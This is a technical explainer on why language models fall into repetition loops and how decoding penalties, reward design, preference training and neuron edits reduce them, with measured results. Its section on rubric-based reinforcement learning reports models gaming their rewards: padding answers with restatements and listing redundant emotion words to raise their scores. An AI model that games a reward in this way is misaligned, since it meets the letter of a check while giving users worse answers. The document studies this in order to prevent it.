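If the correct bracket has a logit of 20 and the penalty is 1.3, its logit must exceed its rival's by at least 4.6, so it must be about 100 times as probable. At 1.1, it only has to be about six times as probable. This fits what Hollows measured when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote JSON for 200 real-world specifications: 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% at 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Ollama, another program for running models locally, uses 1.1 by default, so some users have a penalty switched on without having chosen it.

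Software can avoid both problems by applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the raw logits. With this change, 97% of the JSON outputs were valid at a penalty of 1.3. But the same value then has a weaker effect, and on four of seven models Hollows found no value that reduced repetition as much as an ordinary penalty of 1.15.

### Penalties on repeated sequences

Single-token penalties apply equally to a comma and to the start of a loop. Other methods look for repeated sequences. The strictest, n-gram blocking, forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. This always stops long exact loops, but it also forbids correct repeats. With n = 3, a list of EU member states could contain the phrase "joined in 2004" only once. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that blocking lowered Llama-3-70B's scores by at least ten percentage points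 on both a knowledge benchmark and a school mathematics benchmark.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* presents a gentler method, known as DRY. It penalises a token only if the token would extend an exact copy of earlier text:

z′ = z − λ × b^(M − a)

M is the number of tokens just before this one that match the earlier passage. The defaults in llama.cpp are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, and there is no penalty if M is below 2. The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 2.45 for four and 7.5 for six. For a match of 20 tokens it is about 19,000, which is enough to break any loop.

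In tests on three small models, the share of steps that extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens fell by 47% with DRY and by 33% with the multiplicative penalty. A control that disturbed the logits equally often, but without looking for matches, had almost no effect.

#### Why short lines and JSON records escape

DRY makes an exception for formatting. A match can't continue across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and these symbols are never penalised. Chat transcripts and tables need this exception because they have to repeat their labels and layout. When the DRY researchers removed it, DRY wrongly penalised structural tokens more than 23 times as often.

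The exception also limits the penalty. When a model keeps writing the record {"name": "Volans"}, a quotation mark or colon interrupts the match every few tokens, and M starts again from zero. If the longest stretch without such a symbol has g tokens, M can never exceed g − 1. For g = 6, the penalty stops at 4.29, however many copies the model has written. Because the DRY penalty is then bounded, the loop locks again under top-p 0.9 once q reaches 0.9985.

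To test how exempt symbols limit DRY, Chen and Wang inserted a colon, which DRY exempts, into repeated sentences at fixed intervals. Of the sequences that were locked in a loop under top-p, DRY left all of them locked with a colon after every two tokens, 61% with one after every six, and 0.2% with one after every eight. With semicolons, which DRY does not exempt, none stayed locked. The same limit appeared in ordinary generation, where 199 loops survived DRY across six models and none had more than seven tokens in a row without an exempt symbol.

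Their remedy is an extra penalty based on how often a continuation has occurred, regardless of formatting:

count penalty = 0.8 × 3^(c − 2)

Here c is the number of earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before the same next token. The penalty starts at 0.8 when c reaches 2 and triples with each further match, reaching 64.8 at c = 6. The strongest lock measured needed a penalty of 37.6, so about six matches are enough to break any of the measured locks.

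The count term also needs an exact 24-token match, so the changing line numbers in the list of Volans would probably keep it from working, as they do with most loop detectors. DRY can match only the few tokens since the last number. A single-token penalty acts on the repeated name, so a mild one may be worth trying on numbered lists.

Ginart and colleagues propose penalising tokens that would make the recent text easier to compress. With this penalty, open reasoning models ran under greedy decoding without degenerate repetition, while up to 4% or more of answers degenerated with the frequency and multiplicative penalties.

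### Measured effects on loops

The table shows how many of each model's 150 repeated sequences stayed locked through the last ten measured copies. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the eleven models.

| Setting | Sequences that stayed locked |
|---|---|
| No cut-off | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 85–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 89–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 and presence penalty 1.0 | 19–100% |
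| Top-p 0.9 and frequency penalty 0.5 over 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Top-p 0.9 and multiplicative penalty 1.1 over 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Top-p 0.9 and frequency penalty over the whole text | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 and DRY | 0–2% |
| Top-p 0.9, DRY and count term | 0% |

The low figures for the bounded penalties all come from one model, Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77% of the sequences locked.

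DRY looks almost perfect here because few of the test sequences had exempt symbols close together. Structured answers have many more of them. Chen and Wang had five models write 1,800 such answers under each of four settings, starting from the developers' recommended sampling:

| Setting | Answers with a loop | Answers that looped until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended sampling | 348 | 319 |
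| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

The 34 remaining loops ended by themselves, typically after five or six copies on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the improvement was only apparent, because a few exact loops turned into lines that were similar but not identical. Adding the count term to DRY still reduced the share of answers with either kind of repetition, from 21% to 14% on Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 21% on Llama-3.1-8B.

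Fewer loops did not always mean many more useful items. Coverage in the next table counts every different item, correct or not.

| Model and setting | Coverage | Duplicate share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, recommended sampling | 34.0% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, DRY | 40.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DRY and count term | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, temperature 1, no cut-off | 40.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recommended sampling | 66.1% | 23.0% |
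| Llama-3.1-8B, DRY | 71.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DRY and count term | 73.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 1, no cut-off | 46.7% | 8.9% |

DRY reduced duplicates and improved coverage on both models. Adding the count term reduced duplicates further but left coverage about the same. The duplicate share alone can mislead. On Llama, pure sampling removed most of the duplicates, but the answers also contained far fewer different items than before.

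A frequency penalty over the whole text left no sequence locked in a loop in the earlier test, but it had a similar drawback. A penalty of only 0.1 lowered Llama's coverage from 66.1% to 43.3%.

### What the penalties cost

Mathematical derivations need exact repetition because each line copies expressions from the one before. DRY penalises these copies from the third token on. With DRY, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 91.9% on school mathematics (GSM8K) and from 83.0% to 68.8% on harder competition problems (MATH-500). Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.1 points on GSM8K and 11.4 on MATH-500. In one answer, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as the result.

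This conflicts with *Don't Repeat Yourself*, which found that DRY caused no loss of accuracy on GSM8K for Llama-3-70B and recommends leaving it on in general-purpose chat. The larger model and easier problems probably explain much of the difference. When Chen and Wang tried that paper's shorter look-back of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below its normal level on MATH-500. The count term alone kept both models within about one point of their normal accuracy.

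Penalties also interfere when the user asks for repetition. In a strict test of 160 requests to copy text several times, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times without a penalty, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count term alone. In another test, each record in a table had to contain the same note. With DRY, every one of these tasks scored zero because the models put extra spaces into the later copies, which avoided the penalty but made the records wrong.

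The multiplicative penalty can also damage ordinary code and prose. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long Rust program 30 times. At a penalty of 1.30, 22 answers ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained broken code. The model first used the correct command `writeln!`, then replaced it with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. Its refusals also changed from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the code was fine, and the largest Gemma 4 model had no trouble even at 1.30. These results come from a single programming prompt, so they don't prove that 1.15 is a safe limit.

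Even a moderate penalty may only replace one kind of failure with another. When the largest Gemma 4 model answered the three difficult list prompts with the longer length limits, a penalty of 1.15 reduced tight loops from 24 to 4 in 48 runs. But soft loops rose from 2 to 9, and runs that were still correcting themselves at the limit rose from 6 to 17. Natural stops increased only from 16 to 18. The 26B model benefited much more, with natural stops rising from 14 to 29.

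### Settings for different tasks

The developers' recommended settings are the best starting point for any task. From there, it makes sense to change one setting at a time and rerun the same prompts after each change. The right change depends on how much exact repetition a correct answer needs.

DRY suits prose well because prose needs little repetition. In Chen and Wang's tests, 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's prose answers looped under the recommended settings, and none did with DRY. But DRY can't make a weak model write well at great length. When Roush and colleagues forced models to write 16,000 tokens, DRY reduced the loop rate from 95–100% to 27–38% but barely changed the quality score. DRY is also a poor fit for songs and other texts with a refrain. Llama-3.1-8B failed every request for a repeated chorus when DRY was on.

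**Itemised lists** benefit most from DRY with the count term. Chen and Wang added the count term in their own modification of llama.cpp, so many users will have only ordinary DRY, which still gave better lists than no penalty. If a numbered list keeps collapsing, a small multiplicative penalty is worth testing. Adding a penalty of 1.05 to DRY with the count term raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 38.2% to 46.8%, but made no real difference on Llama-3.1-8B. Any new items still need a fact check.

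For code, the safest choice is a temperature of at most 1 and no strong penalty on repetition. Roush and colleagues tested agents based on Qwen3.5-9B on 100 real software problems. With top-p 0.9, the agents solved 36 at temperature 1 and none at temperature 2. Programs reuse names and expressions much as derivations do, so DRY is likely to cause errors in code too.

The right settings for structured data depend on whether the model or the prompt supplies the content. If the model has to invent the records, as with sample data, loops are common and the count term helps. If the prompt already determines every record, loops are rare and DRY does more harm than good. On 24 such tasks, DRY lowered F1 from 31.3% to 18.6% on Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 24.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. With the count term alone, both models scored about 27%, which is not clearly different from their normal results. A multiplicative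 penalty of 1.3 is a bad idea for JSON in either case.

Reasoning models should not run at temperature 0. Developers usually suggest 0.6 to 1, partly to prevent loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). On competition mathematics, Roush and colleagues found that six models averaged 30.6% under greedy decoding and 42.4% at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95. At 1.3 the average fell to 27.4%, below the greedy score. If a model still loops at the recommended temperature, adding the count term alone is better than adding DRY, because it stops exact loops without DRY's loss of accuracy.

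## Training or editing a model to repeat less, and checking the result

Decoding settings change how the software picks the next token but leave the model's probabilities unchanged. A developer can change those probabilities by training the model further or by editing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Either can reduce repetition, but training can also cause it if the score that guides the training favours long answers.

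### Rewards that teach padding

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If a task has no single right answer, developers often use a rubric and let an LLM judge decide which criteria each answer meets:

reward = (weight of the criteria met) / (total weight)

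Suppose a rubric for ten sleep tips has three criteria: the answer gives ten tips (weight 3), the advice is correct (weight 3) and the layout is clear (weight 2). An answer with five good tips scores 5/8. An answer that words each of those five tips in two ways scores 8/8, so training on this rubric pushes the model towards repeating itself. If the first criterion requires ten different tips, both answers score 5/8. Also adding a criterion that no tip repeats another, with weight 3, gives the five-tip answer 8/11 and the repetitive one 5/11.

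Many rubrics resemble the first version. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with such rubrics, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. These results came from the run with the more accurate of two training judges, so a better judge did not solve the problem.

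The researchers did not count repeats, and they describe the link between the rubrics and the longer answers as a correlation. The number of false claims also rose, so some of the extra length was new material.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct example, because its reward ignored repeats. The model watches a video of a person and lists words for the person's emotions. The scoring software merges synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful", groups related emotions, removes duplicates and computes F1. A second word for the same emotion therefore doesn't lower the score, while extra words improve the chance of matching the answer key. After training on this score, the model wrote long lists full of redundant words.

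The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the list had more words than the key. The middle column of the table shows the multiplier for a six-word list and a three-word key.

| Penalty | Multiplier | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log(words in key) / log(words in list) | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| words in key / words in list | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (words in list − words in key + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

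All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, with a loss of less than one point. The strictest also made the reward deteriorate, so the researchers prefer the other two. Each penalty depends on the number of words, so it also lowers the reward for a correct word that the key omits.

Changing the judging criteria during training may also reduce repetition. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the model compared its stories in pairs, and every 100 steps the researchers added a criterion, with the newest carrying half the weight. By step 1,300, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in about 75% of comparisons, while training with a fixed rubric levelled off early at 55–65%. These comparisons measured overall quality, so the stories may not have repeated less. The two methods also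 differed in how the judge scored the stories, so the changing criteria may not explain the whole gap.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. In its example of a shortcut, a model opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which meets the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. Dropping criteria makes such a shortcut less reliable, but it can't add a penalty for repeats if the rubric lacks one.

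### Penalising repetition in the reward

Developers can also lower the reward when an answer repeats itself. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with a reward that depended partly on length began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Training with a penalty on repeated word sequences led to shorter reasoning and better results than training without one. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens themselves, probably because the feedback then showed where the fault was. The less accurate the model was, the stronger the penalty had to be.

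Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy. *HAPO* (2025), a method for teaching models to reason concisely, tested this one:

penalty = (tokens in repeated three-token sequences) / (all tokens)

Subtracting the repetition penalty from the reward made answers shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5%, 8% and 9%, approximately, on three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest a smaller weight or longer sequences. Like DRY, the penalty may discourage the copying that derivations need.

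*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by exempting correct answers from the penalty. In its worked example, models repeat early steps of a solution to collect partial credit. A judge flags circular reasoning, and the reward drops by 0.3 only if the final answer is wrong. A nearly correct answer that would normally score 0.6 therefore scores 0.3 if the reasoning is circular. The exemption protects necessary copying, but it also leaves correct answers full of repeats unpenalised.

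For lists, the penalty should apply to repeated items. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that a medical model repeated phrases to earn a length reward, and it uses a penalty on repeated three-word sequences. That penalty would miss the repeats in the numbered list of Volans. Either the duplicate share or F1 with duplicates counted as errors would register all 40 surplus lines. The reward also needs a fact check, or the model may learn to replace repeated items with invented ones.

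Rewarding length doesn't always lead to repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward based only on format and length. Repetition was high at first, mostly because of formatting errors, but dropped after 15 training steps and stayed low.

Developers can watch for padding during training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, the typical sign is a median answer length that keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, often between steps 100 and 200. To reduce repetition, the guide recommends penalising repeats, limiting the reward for length, and strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model.

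### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

Other methods train directly against repeated text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, also lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, such as those already in the text. For an unwanted token with probability p, it adds this term to the training loss:

extra loss = −log(1 − p)

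The term is 2.3 at p = 0.9 but only 0.1 at p = 0.1, so training acts mainly on the repeats the model is most likely to produce. A second version of the method applies the same term to repeated sequences in text the model has generated.

Xu and colleagues' 2022 study of self-reinforcement also introduced a training method, called DITTO. They repeated a sentence many times and trained the model to give each token a lower probability in every new copy:

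target probability in copy n = λ × probability in copy n − 1

With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy gets a target of 0.4 in the next. This counteracts the usual rise in probability from copy to copy. But the training text consists of exact copies, so it resembles a tight loop more than a list with changing line numbers.

### Antidoom

Liquid AI's Antidoom method trains the model only at the point where a loop begins. It adapts Antislop, an earlier method for removing patterns that a model overuses. Both use Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), a relative of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO, a common form of preference training, makes a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one, and FTPO does the same for a single token.

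1. **Provoke loops.** The model answers prompts designed to cause loops, at low temperature.
2. **Find the first token of the first repeat.** In "Wait, let me check. Wait, let me check.", this is the second "Wait". It becomes the rejected token.
3. **Choose alternatives.** The software takes the model's other most probable tokens at that position, removes fragments and symbols, and keeps up to 20.
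4. **Balance the examples.** In an early version of Liquid AI's model LFM2.5-2.6B, " the" started 11.4% of the loops, " So" 4.5% and "Alternatively" 3.2%. Training too hard against a few common tokens would damage the model's reasoning.
5. **Train on that position.** FTPO makes the alternatives more probable relative to the rejected token. Using several alternatives makes it less likely that another overused token takes its place. FTPO also keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.
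6. **Stop early.** Training ends when the alternatives beat the rejected token in about 35% of the examples. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

Liquid AI reports that, after training, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training examples teach nothing new about mathematics or code. For LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting the examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

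Before the repair, a higher temperature improved scores by reducing loops. Afterwards, both models did best at low temperatures, so developers should test their decoding settings again after a repair. A second round of Antidoom can also help, because removing some loops may expose others that start with different tokens.

#### An outside test

Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with Antidoom and tested it on 400 prompts not used in training. With early stopping, loops fell from 181 to 0 by Antidoom's detector and from 74 to 0 by their own detector. This supports the developer's claim, although the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

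Early stopping also mattered in this test. When the researchers trained the model for a full pass through the data, the two detectors still found 26 and 23 loops. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88.2% to 15.4%, and five other benchmark scores dropped sharply.

Antidoom did not reduce looping in Gemma 4 E4B. The number of loops stayed at 18 in 96 answers, as four disappeared and four new ones appeared. The process produced only 2,080 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. E4B's loops were mostly collapsed lists, which Antidoom's detector tends to miss, so the training pairs may have contained few of them.

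### Clean examples and preference pairs

Training on whole answers can also reduce repetition, but the choice of examples affects what else the model learns. *One Byte, One Token* had its byte-level Qwen model write four answers to each prompt, with the model's loop safeguard turned off so that faults would show. Software labelled an answer clean if it ended by itself and had little repetition, and faulty if it hit the length limit or had a lot of repetition.

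They then used DPO on pairs of clean and faulty answers. The faulty answers were much longer, with a median of 4,918 bytes against 634 for the clean ones. The developers therefore divided each answer's reward by its length:

reward = β × (log p − log p₀) / length

Here p is the answer's probability in the model during training, p₀ is its probability before training, and β sets the strength.

DPO with 4,460 pairs reduced faulty answers from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. In the next attempt, the developers first fine-tuned the model on its own clean answers, choosing the shortest correct ones for logic problems. Accuracy after DPO was then 92.7%.

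A third round reduced faulty answers to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. In 211 of 252 answers with a reasoning section, that section had fewer than 60 characters. The developers attribute this to their rule of preferring the shortest answers, which tended to select those with no reasoning.

The revised rule is meant to make the chosen and rejected answers differ only in the fault. Both must use the same language for their reasoning and be as close as possible in total length, and the chosen answer must have at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one. For a list, a good pair would be ten different sleep tips and, in the same layout, ten entries of which five are restatements. Pairing five tips with ten repetitive entries could instead teach the model to write shorter lists.

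DPO training on small sets of 169 and 218 preference pairs did not help. After training on 218 pairs, the model favoured the chosen answer in only 37.5% of pairs and repeated itself more. The developers deleted the model weights from the DPO experiments, so nobody can retest those versions. Fine-tuning on 200 clean long examples did better, ending the repetition on one long Chinese task. The evidence for clean examples is still limited, since 513 others made no clear difference on English inputs.

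### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to reduce loops in Gemma 4 by editing individual neurons, without further training. Each neuron computes a number, called its activity, and adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state in proportion to that number. An edit can switch off, strengthen or reverse this contribution.

To find candidates, the researchers recorded an answer with a loop and switched off one layer at a time to see which layers affected the next token of the loop. They then ranked the neurons in a promising layer by this score:

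score = −sum over positions of [a × ∂(log p)/∂a]

Here a is the neuron's activity and p is the probability of the next loop token. The score estimates how log p would change if the neuron were switched off. A negative score means the neuron supports the loop.

The researchers used this ranking only as a starting point, because the top 100 neurons for different loops from the same prompt in E4B overlapped by only about 10%. They tried many edits and kept those that reduced loops in complete answers without much effect on benchmark scores.

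Edits to E2B had to be tested on complete answers because their effect on a single token did not show which edit worked best. In one constellation loop, the model gave the first part of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Layers 13 to 15 produced this token, but the most effective neuron to edit was in layer 10. Switching it off changed the token's probability by less than 0.0001 at any one position, but the researchers think this small effect accumulated over hundreds of tokens. Reversing the neuron worked better than switching it off, possibly because other neurons could compensate when it was only switched off.

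The 26B model sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers switched off three of its 3,840 experts. The model had used each of them for less than 6% of tokens before a recorded loop and for more than 60% during it.

The next table shows results for new random seeds and six prompts that were not used to choose the edits. Each model gave 96 answers before the edit and 96 after. Coverage is reported for lists with a known set of answers.

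| Model | Edit | Loops | Natural stops | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 strengthened | 6 → 1 | 90 → 81 | 79.5% → 69.5% |
| E4B | 3 neurons switched off | 18 → 2 | 85 → 87 | 88.2% → 89.3% |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 9 → 6 | 50 → 50 | 99.2% → 99.0% |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 → 3 | 57 → 60 | 90.8% → 91.1% |

In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. All of them came from four prompts that reworded earlier test prompts, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of list. When the researchers allowed for differences between prompts, the 95% interval for the overall reduction was 1.8 to 18 percentage points, but the interval for each model included zero.

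#### The single-neuron edit

In a paper on when one neuron can fix loops, reversing the layer-10 neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On the new tests, it only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 answers. Five loops disappeared and three new ones appeared, a difference that could easily be chance. The average number of different items per answer also fell, from 50.4 to 45.8. There is little evidence that the edit works beyond the prompts and seeds used to choose it.

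#### Random edits as a control

Disturbing a model in almost any way might break some loops. To test this, the researchers made five random edits to each model, changing the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers and in the same way.

In E4B with thinking off, the chosen edit left no loops in 48 answers, while the random edits each left between 7 and 10. The chosen edit also did better than every random edit in E4B with thinking on, in E2B with thinking off and in 31B with thinking on. In the 26B model it did no better than random edits. With thinking off, for example, it left 4 loops, and the random edits each left between 2 and 5. The original 31B model had no loops with thinking off, so no edit could improve on it.

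### Why fewer loops are not enough

An answer without a loop may still be incomplete or wrong. Antidoom's detector found loops in 181 Qwen answers before the early-stopped Antidoom training and in none of them afterwards. But only 68 of the 181 stopped naturally after training, and the other 113 still ran to the 4,000-token limit. Some of those 113 may have been making progress when the software cut them off, while others may have been stuck in a self-correction loop.

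Lazaridis and colleagues call this state "doom looping", but Liquid AI uses "doom loop" for any repeated span. In one case, the 31B model used thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of *The Wire*. Some runs repeated phrases such as "Let me start over" with enough variation that the detector found no loop.

The researchers gave the two larger Gemma models the three hardest list prompts with thinking on and limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table shows how 48 answers from each version ended.

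| Outcome | 26B original | 26B edited | 31B original | 31B edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight loop | 17 | 6 | 24 | 10 |
| Soft loop | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Still correcting itself at the limit | 17 | 29 | 6 | 26 |
| Natural stop | 14 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

The edits removed more than half of the tight loops, but fewer answers ended naturally than before, probably because an edit can't supply facts that the models lack. Adding a repetition penalty of 1.15 to the edited models raised the number of answers that ended naturally to 32 for the 26B model and at least 20 for the 31B model, only slightly more than with the penalty alone.

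An edit can also remove useful behaviour. With the 4,000-token limit, the original 31B model gave a complete list of constellations in five of eight runs, after checking the end of the alphabet in its notes. The edited model did this in one run, and in the others it skipped the check and got stuck correcting itself. When the researchers tried to remove self-correction loops from the 26B model by switching off other experts, it began to loop when listing the original Pokémon, a list it had previously completed without looping.

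E2B lost coverage mainly in the long lists of Pokémon and chemical elements with thinking on, where there were also fewer natural stops. This damage did not show up in standard benchmarks. None of E2B's scores on the five benchmarks used to develop the edits fell by more than 0.74 percentage points.

### A before-and-after checklist

1. **Fix the test first.** Choose the prompts, seeds, decoding settings, length limit and detector before making the repair. Keep some prompts out of the training data and out of any choice between versions. Include entirely new lists as well as reworded requests.

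2. **Run both versions on the same prompts and seeds.** Count the loops that disappeared and the new ones separately. If a repair had no effect, a changed result would be equally likely to go either way. The single-neuron edit removed five loops and added three, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 73% of the time.

3. **Use a second detector and read some answers.** If one detector supplied the training examples, the model may have learned to avoid only the loops that it recognises. Read a random sample of unflagged answers too, and look for reworded repeats and self-correction.

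4. **Record how each answer ended.** Compare natural stops before and after the repair, then repeat the test with a longer limit. This helps to distinguish slow answers from endless ones.

5. **Count the items.** Report coverage, the duplicate share and the invented share.

6. **Test what the repair might damage.** Include mathematics, code, long lists that the model used to complete, and requests that call for repetition, such as a song with a chorus. For a reasoning model, compare the length of the reasoning as well as the accuracy.

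7. **Compare the repair with a simpler change.** For a weight edit, this means random edits of the same size. For training, it could be the original model with a mild repetition penalty, or the same amount of fine-tuning on clean answers.

8. **Set the pass mark in advance.** One possible rule is that loops must fall by at least half, natural stops must not fall, and coverage may drop by no more than two percentage points. On the new prompts, the E4B and 31B edits pass. The 26B edit fails because it removed only a third of the loops, and the E2B edit fails on natural stops and coverage. With the longer limits, the 31B edit fails too, because natural stops fell from 16 to 10.
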